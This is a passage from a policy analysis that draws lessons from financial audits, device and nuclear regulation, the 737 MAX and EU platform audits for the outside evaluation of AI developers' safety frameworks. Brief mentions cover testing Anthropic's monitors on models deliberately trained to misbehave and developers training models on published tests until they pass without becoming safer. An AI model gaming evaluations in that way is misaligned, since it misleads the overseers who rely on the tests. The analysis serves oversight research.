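Research on whether companies then repair their controls is fairly encouraging. In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality*, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that companies whose auditors confirmed a repair went on to report more reliable accruals than companies that hadn't repaired their controls. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on estimates and timing rather than cash. The finding suggests that the repairs made reporting more reliable,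 although a company that fixes its controls may also have hired a better finance chief, which could explain the improvement.

The pressure works less well on the worst cases. In *The Failure to Remediate Previously Disclosed Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls*, Hammersley, Myers and Zhou (2012) found that companies were less likely to fix their weaknesses when these were more widespread and the companies' operations were more complex. Companies that did not fix them faced larger increases in audit fees, and their auditors were more likely to resign.

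Auditors and managers also miss many control weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked at companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had reported a weakness while the errors were happening. So although an adverse opinion is good evidence of a problem, a clean opinion is much weaker evidence that the controls are sound.

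### What happens when a company refuses access

An auditor that can't get the evidence it needs for an opinion on controls must either withdraw or disclaim, which means stating publicly that it gives no opinion and why. Managers' refusal to sign the written statements the auditor asks for also counts as a restriction on the audit.

The rules for auditing the accounts are slightly more flexible. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor who lacks some evidence can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the possible effects of whatever the auditor couldn't check. But if the client imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion.

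The SEC treats a disclaimer on a company's accounts, or a qualification about missing evidence, as a sign that the company hasn't had the audit the law requires. The annual report then counts as late, which can stop the company from using the short forms for selling new shares quickly and issuing shares to employees. But the SEC accepts an annual report with an adverse opinion on controls, so a company with a bad control is usually better off letting the auditor find it than hiding the evidence.

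An auditor's resignation doesn't easily end the matter for the company either. A listed company must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor, and the former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Any replacement auditor will also want to know what happened.

AI evaluators have nothing comparable. When Anthropic dropped a planned check during METR's November study, METR could only mention this in the published version, and Anthropic did not lose any legal right or miss any deadline as a result. An evaluator could still adopt the disclaimer by refusing to give a conclusion on any subject the company had kept it from examining.

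The PCAOB also tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the tests they performed, because a long list might overshadow the disclaimer. An AI evaluator could mislead readers in the same way by describing three weeks of testing before mentioning that it never saw the incident logs. But AI evaluators, unlike accountants, often produce test results that other scientists can use, so they should probably put the disclaimer first and publish the tests separately.

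### Keeping clients' secrets

The professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids an accountant to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent. The main exceptions are for subpoenas and other legal duties, reviews of the accountant's work, and professional disciplinary investigations.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act also requires an auditor to report formally to a client's board if the auditor concludes that the client has broken the law in a way that materially affects its accounts, and management and the board don't take proper action. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its report, even if it resigns. A contract between an AI developer and its auditor could similarly require the auditor to send a regulator any finding of serious danger that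 the board had ignored.

Investors never see most of the evidence behind an audit opinion, much as readers never saw most of the evidence behind METR's November study. But investors can rely on the opinion more easily because its wording is standard, the tests behind it follow published rules, and PCAOB inspectors read the working papers of a sample of audits. The inspectors do roughly the job of a second cleared reader. Their inspections also put an audit firm's registration at risk. If the PCAOB revokes it, companies can no longer include that firm's reports in new filings and will generally need another firm to redo the audits.

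When PCAOB inspectors find defects in an audit firm's quality control, the PCAOB keeps that part of the report private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. An evaluator could do the same when it recommends a change to an AI developer's framework, probably with a much shorter limit, since Anthropic can issue several versions of its framework in 12 months. The developer would have time to act without public embarrassment, but the evaluator would publish any recommendation the developer ignored.

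Even this system is not settled. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to change the inspections and a new standard on firms' quality control. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

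### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000, the energy trading company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work in the 1990s, so it was partly auditing its own work.

Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen helped with the accounting for these deals and then audited the results. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals, on top of its regular audit fees. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work.

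In October 2001 Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. In November it corrected its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at Andersen, Enron's auditor, had shredded audit documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost no business left. The SEC had to write a special provision for companies that could no longer get a proper report from Andersen.

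The SEC had already seen the danger in auditors selling advice to the companies they audit. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force from February 2001, made most listed companies disclose what other services they bought from their auditors. But it let auditors keep providing valuations and internal audit work until August 2002 and still count as independent, and Enron collapsed during that period.

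Congress went further with section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans an auditor from selling these services to a company it audits:

- bookkeeping and other work on the accounting records or financial statements
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether a deal's price is fair
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or human resources functions
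- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else the PCAOB prohibits by regulation

An auditor can still sell other services, including tax advice, if the audit committee approves them in advance. For cases the list doesn't cover, the SEC asks whether the work would give the auditor and client shared or conflicting interests, or make the auditor check its own work, act as the client's management or staff, or argue the client's case. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it could hardly audit that framework under the test about checking one's own work.

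The Enron case doesn't show how much the advice itself mattered, because Andersen also had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect, and those alone might have led it to tolerate Enron's accounting. Section 201 left those fees in place. If the six AI companies follow the same model, banning their auditors from selling advice would remove one reason for leniency, but the auditors would still want to be hired again.

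### The rule for credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they also rated securities that banks had built from thousands of mortgages. The bank paid for the rating and usually wanted the top grade for as much of the security as possible. Critics told Congress that agencies had advised banks on how to structure these securities to get a certain grade, and had then awarded that grade.

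The SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) responded to credit rating agencies' role in rating securities linked to subprime mortgages. The final version bars an agency from rating a company or security if the agency or an affiliated firm made recommendations about the structure, assets, liabilities or activities involved. The SEC described this as a ban on an agency rating its own work.

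The agency can still explain its reasoning. For example, it may tell a bank that too many of the mortgages come from one region to earn the desired grade, but it breaks the rule if it recommends how to change the mix. The bank has to work out the change itself and resubmit the mortgages, and the agency then assesses them as if they were new.

The SEC rejected several alternatives. Some people wanted to stop banks from changing a security once the rating process had begun, but the SEC thought this could leave banks with securities nobody would buy. Others wanted agencies to disclose the conflict and manage it. The SEC didn't think an agency could stay objective about its own recommendations, whatever it disclosed. It also rejected internal barriers between an agency and an affiliate that sold advice, because the affiliate's success would depend on its clients getting the ratings they wanted,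 and the parent company would profit from that success.

An AI evaluator could use the same dividing line. It could tell a developer, "Your tests don't rule out that this model would help a novice," but not "Add these two tasks and the argument will pass" if it then had to judge the argument. This line would also rule out some useful advice. METR's advice to Anthropic after the 2025 pilot report was useful because it was specific, and included trying Anthropic's monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

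The rule can't stop a client from gaming the rating. Agencies generally let banks use their rating models, so a bank can try different mixes of mortgages until it gets the rating it wants. The SEC accepted this because it wanted transparent ratings and thought the rule would encourage agencies to publish clearer methods. Gaming is a bigger problem for AI, since a developer could train a model on a published test until it passed without becoming any safer.

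The SEC also addressed financial conflicts of interest more directly. Analysts who decide ratings can't take part in negotiating fees, and they can't accept gifts beyond minor refreshments and stationery worth up to $25 at a meeting. In 2014 the SEC added a prohibition concerning sales and marketing. Another rule forbids an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue, though the SEC has granted small agencies temporary exemptions. A firm whose only income came from auditing the six companies in the White House accord could not meet that limit, because even if all six paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its revenue.

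### How auditors comment on accounting standards

Auditors judge a company's accounts against rules that neither they nor the company wrote. In the United States, a private body called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them. Its seven members must cut ties with their previous employers. The FASB gets much of its funding from a levy on listed companies, and the SEC oversees it. It publishes a draft standard, invites written comments, discusses them in public and then votes. It publishes the final standard with any dissents and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main suggestions.

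The large audit firms comment on most of the important draft rules. They know which rules are hard to apply because they have watched hundreds of companies try. They have no vote, but the process comes close to meeting all four conditions for meaningful input. Anthropic could copy the most useful parts by publishing a draft of each major amendment to its framework, taking comments for two weeks, and then answering the main ones.

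Auditors don't always argue for stricter rules. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced many companies' reported profits. The large accounting firms joined their clients in opposing the proposal, and the Senate passed a resolution against it by 88 votes to 9. The FASB then let companies disclose the expense in a footnote instead. It didn't require them to deduct it from profits until 2004, after Enron's collapse. AI evaluators might also hesitate to support a rule that all their clients disliked.

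The PCAOB sets the rules for auditing, as opposed to accounting. It took over from the accounting profession, which had written its own, and the SEC must approve its standards. It has been slower to let outsiders help choose which problems it works on. In June it asked for comments on its agenda for the first time, according to *PCAOB Wants to Hear From You About Its Standard-Setting Agenda* (Bramwell, 2026). *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB updated the agenda around the end of September.

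Auditors do have a say when a company voluntarily switches from one acceptable accounting method to another. The company must justify the new method as preferable and file a letter in which its auditor agrees. The SEC's staff have objected when the company and auditor couldn't show that the new method was preferable, and the fact that others in the industry use it may not be a good enough reason. The company doesn't need a letter for a change that a new standard requires.

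This letter is the best precedent in financial auditing for giving an auditor influence over a company's rules. Under a similar rule, when Anthropic amended its research threshold in July, an outside reviewer would have had to agree publicly that the new definition was better than the old one. Anthropic would still have written the definition, but it would have had to persuade someone who knew the evidence. Developers could still strengthen their frameworks quickly if the rule applied only to changes that loosened or redefined a commitment. The main weakness is that the company picks and pays the auditor, who may agree too easily.

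### What does not carry over to AI

Financial auditors apply settled standards. For an audit of controls, the auditor and management must use the same recognised set of criteria, and the body that issued them must have consulted the public widely. Most American companies use criteria from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. The accounting firm PwC wrote the 2013 edition of those criteria, so an audit firm has helped to shape what its whole profession applies. No AI developer's safety framework would qualify under these rules, because each company wrote its own.

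This also limits what an AI auditor can conclude about design. The auditor in the sales example could call the $5 million threshold too high because the aim of producing accounts without material errors came from outside the company. A developer that chooses both its thresholds and the level of risk they are meant to prevent can make almost any threshold look well designed. Legislators could set the aim without setting the thresholds. Illinois already defines catastrophic risk, and could require an auditor to judge whether a developer's thresholds would catch models that pose it.

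American listed companies also have a legal duty to be audited, and the consequences that deter them from refusing access depend on that duty. The White House accord is voluntary, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, a developer whose auditor disclaims an opinion can still release its next model on schedule. Illinois could close part of this gap by treating a disclaimed audit as no audit. Shareholders may not press developers to give auditors access. They want reliable accounts because their money is at stake, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares in its developer.

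Accountants can usually measure what they are looking for. Five contracts of $4 million each add up to $20 million, and a company can't normally overstate an account by more than the amount it has recorded there. Nobody can add up weaknesses in a model's safeguards in this way or set an upper limit on the harm. A finding about an AI system can also soon be out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warn, whereas a company's accounts for last year stay the same unless it corrects them.

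Financial auditors also rely on judgement, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The PCAOB lets them decide that there is a "reasonable possibility" of an error without giving a percentage. When they audit very uncertain figures, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans, they examine the bank's method and assumptions and compare its earlier estimates with the losses that followed. METR could do something similar with Anthropic's estimates of how fast AI is speeding up its research, if Anthropic fixed its method in advance and kept a record of its forecasts. After a few risk reports, METR would know whether the estimates tended to be too low.

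## What product, nuclear and platform regulation shows

Financial auditors mostly examine what a company has already done. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear reactors often comment earlier, while the maker is still planning its tests or revising its design. Their experience shows how an AI developer could use an outsider's advice before it finalizes a threshold. The breast implant and Boeing 737 MAX cases show what can happen when outsiders see too little.

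### Asking before the test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell the riskier kinds of medical device. It has offered makers comments on future applications since 1995, according to FDA's 2023 edition of its guidance. The current version, FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), calls such a request a Pre-Submission. It works roughly as follows:

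1. The maker describes its device and asks specific questions, such as whether its planned laboratory tests would show that a material is safe inside the body.
2. The agency answers in writing. It aims to do this within about 70 days.
3. If the maker also wants a meeting, it drafts the minutes and the agency checks them.
4. When the maker later applies to sell the device, its application should explain how it dealt with the advice.

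Makers don't have to use the scheme or follow the advice, but a maker that leaves a problem unresolved should explain why. The agency doesn't promise approval in return, and it may raise new questions once it sees the whole application. It has found that its comments are most effective when makers ask for them before testing. It refuses to give a preliminary verdict on finished data, so makers can't use the scheme to try out an application before submitting it.

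An AI developer could consult an evaluator in the same way. Before testing whether a model crosses a biological weapons threshold, it might ask whether a trial with 30 novices over two weeks would be informative. The evaluator might reply that two weeks is too short for novices to get past the first steps, with or without the model's help. The developer can extend the trial fairly easily before it starts, but once it has a reassuring result, it has a reason to defend the two-week length.

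Device makers take the FDA's comments seriously because the same agency later decides whether they can sell the device. A maker that ignores a warning about its trial may have to run the trial again. An AI developer approves its own models, so it risks much less by ignoring an evaluator. It could still copy the fourth step by listing in each risk report the advice it received and what it did about each point.

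The agency also keeps the existence of a request confidential, as far as freedom-of-information law allows. This probably encourages makers to ask awkward questions, but it also keeps the public from finding out how often they reject the answers. The FDA says that early advice may improve applications and shorten reviews. Even if applications that followed a Pre-Submission did better, that might be because careful companies are more likely to ask for advice.

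Seventy days would be slow for a company that revises its framework as often as Anthropic does. American device law has a partial solution, the "predetermined change control plan". The maker of a device describes in advance the changes it expects to make, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency strongly recommends discussing a draft plan in a Pre-Submission. An AI developer and its reviewer could similarly agree that the developer may add safeguards or correct wording at once, but must send the reviewer any new definition of a threshold before adopting it.

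### Issues that stay open until the regulator closes them

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency assess new reactor designs before construction starts. According to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*, they developed this process, the Generic Design Assessment, after the government's 2006 Energy Review. The process is voluntary, but a company that skipped it would face much the same questions when it applied for a licence to build.

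General Nuclear System's *The GDA process* explains from the designer's side that regulators have the most influence early on, because a proposal is easier to change than a power station once construction has begun or a supplier has made the expensive parts. The company took a Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, through the assessment. ONR dates the preparatory step to January 2017, three increasingly detailed steps to November 2017, November 2018 and February 2020, and acceptance to February 2022. The regulators published their technical reports at the end of each step.

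The regulators also publish their objections. A "regulatory observation" identifies a possible shortfall that needs further work, while a "regulatory issue" is serious enough to prevent acceptance. The designer has to produce a plan for resolving each one, and the regulators publish that too, so anyone can see what the designer promised and whether the regulators were satisfied.

The clearest example of their influence is the EPR, a French reactor design. In April 2009 British inspectors raised an issue about its computer systems. The system that ran the reactor in normal conditions was too closely connected to the one that protected it in an emergency, so a single fault might have disabled both. The French and Finnish regulators joined them in a public statement that November. The designers, EDF and Areva, then separated the systems further and added a backup that used no computers.

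In December 2011 the regulators gave the EPR interim acceptance, with 31 issues still open. EDF and Areva closed them all and received full acceptance in December 2012. Westinghouse's AP1000 received interim acceptance at the same time with 51 open issues, but Westinghouse paused the work until it had a British customer, and the AP1000 didn't receive full acceptance until March 2017. In both cases the designer couldn't get full acceptance until the regulators decided the issues were closed.

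No AI evaluator has that power, but one could keep a public list of open issues with a developer's framework, on the understanding that only the evaluator could close them. One entry might read: "The research threshold has no baseline period. Raised November 2026. Open." The developer could still release models while an issue was open, so the list wouldn't slow it down much. But if the developer left the issue unresolved for a year, journalists and legislators could easily notice.

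The list would also work if much of the information stayed secret. General Nuclear System explains in its *Final Submissions* that it decided what to redact from its published documents, in line with the regulators' guidance. These redactions matter less than Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study, because British regulators with the power to refuse acceptance had assessed the design themselves.

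The UK HPR1000 spent five years in assessment, which would be far too long for AI. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, but a company may replace its best AI model several times a year. An evaluator would do better to assess the framework, which changes less than the models, and examine only the parts the developer has amended since the last assessment.

### Inspectors who announced their visits

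European governments leave the assessment of many medical devices to private organisations called notified bodies. Governments designate these bodies, but each manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fees. The White House accord proposes a similar arrangement for AI, except that no government has to approve the auditors.

The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone but secretly filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By most estimates, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In December 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud and sentenced him to four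 years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, according to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud, since PIP hadn't bought enough approved gel for all the implants it sold.

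The Court found that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take such steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This rule was flawed because an inspector who sees only what the company has prepared is unlikely to find such evidence.

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made the visits compulsory but required only one every five years. The notified body has to keep its plan for the visits secret from the manufacturer and test a sample of devices. The regulation also bans it from selling advice on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices it assesses, though it may still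 give general training on the rules. The ban wouldn't have prevented the PIP fraud, because the manufacturer deceived its notified body without needing its advice.

AI auditors could use both remedies that TÜV Rheinland neglected. An auditor could send test requests to a live model on random days and see whether the classifiers blocked them. Even a monthly check would probably have caught the apparently accidental eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Computing records could serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices. If a developer says it spent three weeks trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, its records should show the computing power it used.

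These checks would also improve an auditor's advice on the framework. If the classifiers were off during two of 60 checks, the auditor could recommend a limit on downtime and explain why the company currently exceeds it. Someone who has only read the company's description of its safeguards wouldn't know the framework needed such a limit.

### A change that the reviewers didn't hear about

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when a House of Representatives committee investigated the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. Regulators delegate this work because the company has most of the expertise, which is also the usual argument for letting AI developers assess their own models.

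The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. In Boeing's early design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from one sensor could activate it.

Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements agreed, believing that MCAS would almost never operate in normal flight. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change to MCAS in November 2016 and concealed it from this group. A jury later acquitted one of them, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too.

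In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS reacted to false sensor readings by repeatedly forcing down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots of the first aircraft had not been told that the software existed.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the training group did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had also found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, so nobody at the FAA had assessed it as a whole. The FAA had every right to ask about MCAS, but the people who needed to ask had no reason to think it had changed. METR's internal secrecy rules could likewise stop information from passing between its model testers and its framework specialists.

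In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and about later changes to them. AI auditors need a similar clause in their contracts. Suppose an evaluator agrees in March that a model is safe to use inside the company because a person approves each of its actions. In April the company lets the model act without approval for an hour at a time. The evaluator's conclusion no longer holds, but an evaluator who stopped looking in March wouldn't know that. The contract should require the company to report such changes promptly and allow the evaluator to withdraw the conclusion.

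### Private grades for nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams combine INPO staff with experienced people from other companies' plants. They visit each plant about every two years, spend around two weeks watching people work, and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5.

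INPO sends the grades and reports to the company's chief executive and doesn't publish them. It has also announced grades at an annual meeting of chief executives, which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). There, the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know that another serious accident could ruin them all. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the company money even though it isn't published.

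INPO's private criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had more effect once the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had closed the plant and the owner needed permission to restart it. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. When the owner produced a recovery plan, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management in early 1988. The chief executive and the president soon announced that they were leaving.

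Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse to give a campaign group INPO's reports on plant incidents, partly because INPO might stop volunteering such information if the government released it. But the public then has to judge INPO mainly by results, which are hard to interpret. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after 1980, but the NRC also tightened its rules in that period, and operators had strong financial reasons to keep plants running. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio until workers found a large cavity in March 2002.

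AI developers have a similar common interest, since a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But they compete directly, whereas most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies and could show each other how they ran their plants without losing customers. Anthropic would have more to lose by letting OpenAI's engineers watch its researchers for two weeks.

Independent evaluators could fill the teams instead, and INPO's choice of who reads its reports would still be worth copying. An insurer that covers an AI developer's liability could ask for the auditor's confidential report before setting the premium. The insurer would have its own money at risk and no reason to leak trade secrets. If the auditor considered a threshold too high, the insurer could charge more until the company lowered it. This would require insurers willing to cover very large losses,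 and insurers have little experience on which to base a price for such a risk.

### Adopt the recommendation or explain why not

The EU's Digital Services Act entitles auditors to a written answer. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to children or to elections, and they must take reasonable measures to reduce them. They choose most of the measures themselves, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

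Under Article 37 of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, each company must also pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions. Unless the auditor's opinion is simply "positive", the audit report must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt its own report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify that decision and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It publishes both reports without the confidential parts.

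The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors access to the company's computer systems, testing environments and staff. The company may not interfere with the auditor's report or choice of samples. The auditor can comment on the benchmarks the company uses to measure its own compliance, and so has a formal way to criticise rules the company wrote for itself. The report must include the contract between the auditor and the company as an annex. If the same rule had applied to METR's work for Anthropic, readers could have seen every power to veto or redact in the contract, without relying on METR to mention it.

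Companies published the first round of audit reports, on 19 services, in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives figures from the accounting firm KPMG, which is one of the auditors. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. Across all the obligations audited, 72% of opinions were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. A year later the negative share had fallen to 6%, but 19 of the 21 services with published reports still received a negative opinion overall, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

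Google objected to that rule in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Its auditor, EY, had checked 352 obligations across five services and reached negative conclusions on 21 of them, so all five services failed. Google argued that such a strict standard gives an inaccurate picture because it counts an isolated lapse or a gap in the paperwork as much as a systemic failure. Google has a point, since the number and subject of the negative conclusions are more informative than the overall opinion.

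The audits did get Google to act on problems, and it had dealt with 18 of the 21 by the time it replied, including nine left over from the first audit. EY found that 24 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were not available in all 24 official EU languages. Google published the missing translations for one set, which had been missing in 16 languages. The other 23 were each missing in two languages, and Google promised only to assess them and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". A company can apparently meet the one-month deadline without deciding what to do.

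Auditors can easily check whether a Maltese translation exists. They did much less to check compliance with the obligation to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is the closest equivalent to judging a safety framework. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, asking whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. At least three recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

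The auditors often let the company decide what the law required. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out giving opinions on legal interpretation. EY generally copied the text of the law as its audit criterion and added any definitions Meta had. For instance, Meta defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, but found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate. The audit at least made the number public, so others could object to it.

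Where the Commission was already investigating a company, most auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on some of the most important questions, saying that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law, and Albert suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. AI auditors might be tempted to do the same once regulators begin to investigate AI developers.

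The consulting firm FTI took a different approach in auditing X, Elon Musk's social network. It completed its audit on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Although the Commission was investigating X, FTI concluded that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X had a policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them, and FTI criticised it for treating this purely as a safeguard. FTI thought the policy could also create risk and that X should have examined both effects. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative opinion on these obligations.

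X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and used the procedure to explain why. According to Albert, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation and didn't challenge the refusal in its report. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for its handling of systemic risk.

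The third round of reports, which companies are still publishing, contains a similar refusal. Pornhub again declined to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub hasn't changed its policy, but regulators and readers can now compare its argument with the auditor's, which they can't do when an AI developer rejects private advice on its safety framework.

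Outside standards seem to have helped where auditors were reluctant to interpret the law. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with them. Snapchat added risks to its assessment, including criminals' recruitment of children. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors can ask a company why it departs from them instead of inventing a standard of their own.

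OpenAI, an AI developer, will soon have to undergo these audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the obligations start in January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI's first audit report should be due by about January 2028, because the rules allow a year from the start of the first audited period. OpenAI will then have a month to respond to its auditor's recommendations.

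The audit may have little to do with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how much of the rest of the service the risk assessment must cover. But the law counts foreseeable harm to public security and public health as a systemic risk, so an auditor could argue that the assessment should cover help with making a biological weapon, at least where ChatGPT finds the information by searching. OpenAI would have to follow any resulting recommendation or publicly explain why it wouldn't.

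### The cases compared

| Case | When outsiders are involved | What they can see | What the public can see | Whether the company must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Pre-Submission | Ideally before tests begin | What the maker sends | Usually nothing at this stage | It should explain in its application how it dealt with the advice |
| Generic Design Assessment | From an early stage of the design | The designer's full technical case | Reports, open issues and plans to resolve them | It must resolve the issues to get full acceptance |
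| PIP's notified body | Before certification, then on announced visits | Documents and a factory prepared for the visit | That the product had a certificate | It had to correct any failings the inspectors found |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Throughout, often through Boeing's own staff | In practice, mostly what Boeing told them | Very little before the crashes | It had to satisfy the FAA, which didn't know what to ask |
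| INPO | About every two years | The plant at work and its staff | Almost nothing | Its chief executive faces pressure from peers and the insurer |
| Digital Services Act | Every year, after the period audited | All relevant data, systems and staff | Both reports, without confidential parts | It must adopt each recommendation or justify refusing, within a month |

The Generic Design Assessment comes closest to meeting all four conditions for meaningful input, but it depends on regulators who can refuse to accept a design. Private advice also works better when someone powerful backs it. The FDA can reject a device, and INPO had the backing of the NRC and an insurer. AI evaluators mostly have no such backing, so they need a public reply to their advice more than INPO does.

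A public reply to an auditor's recommendations is weak on its own, as X showed. A company can give a poor reason for rejecting a recommendation, then change auditors and start again. An AI developer's contract with its auditor could make this harder by requiring each rejected recommendation to stay on a public list until an auditor withdraws it or the company adopts it. A new auditor would inherit the list and have to give an opinion on every entry, including any that a regulator was investigating.

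Timing is the easiest thing to improve. The law gives platforms' auditors excellent access, but they start after the company has written its risk assessment, and they mostly check its procedures. The FDA has less access at the Pre-Submission stage but can still prevent a badly designed trial, because the maker consults it before starting. The six companies in the White House accord could likewise consult their auditors in January by sending them the planned tests along with the draft standards.

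## Whether one firm can both advise and audit

If a developer changes its planned tests on its auditor's advice, the auditor will later have to judge tests it helped to design. Accountants call the resulting loss of objectivity a self-review threat. A developer that wants both advice and an audit could hire two firms, but few organisations can do either job.

### The self-review argument

The usual case for keeping the two jobs apart runs as follows:

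1. Anyone who helped to write a safety framework has a stake in its looking sound.
2. Readers need a judgement from someone without that stake.
3. Therefore nobody who advises a developer on its framework should audit it.

The first premise is right about drafting. Suppose an evaluator persuades Anthropic to measure the pace of its research with certain benchmarks, and a year later the models score so highly that the results hardly change. An auditor who had proposed those benchmarks would have to announce that they were masking an acceleration. Most people would find it easier to call the measure imperfect but adequate.

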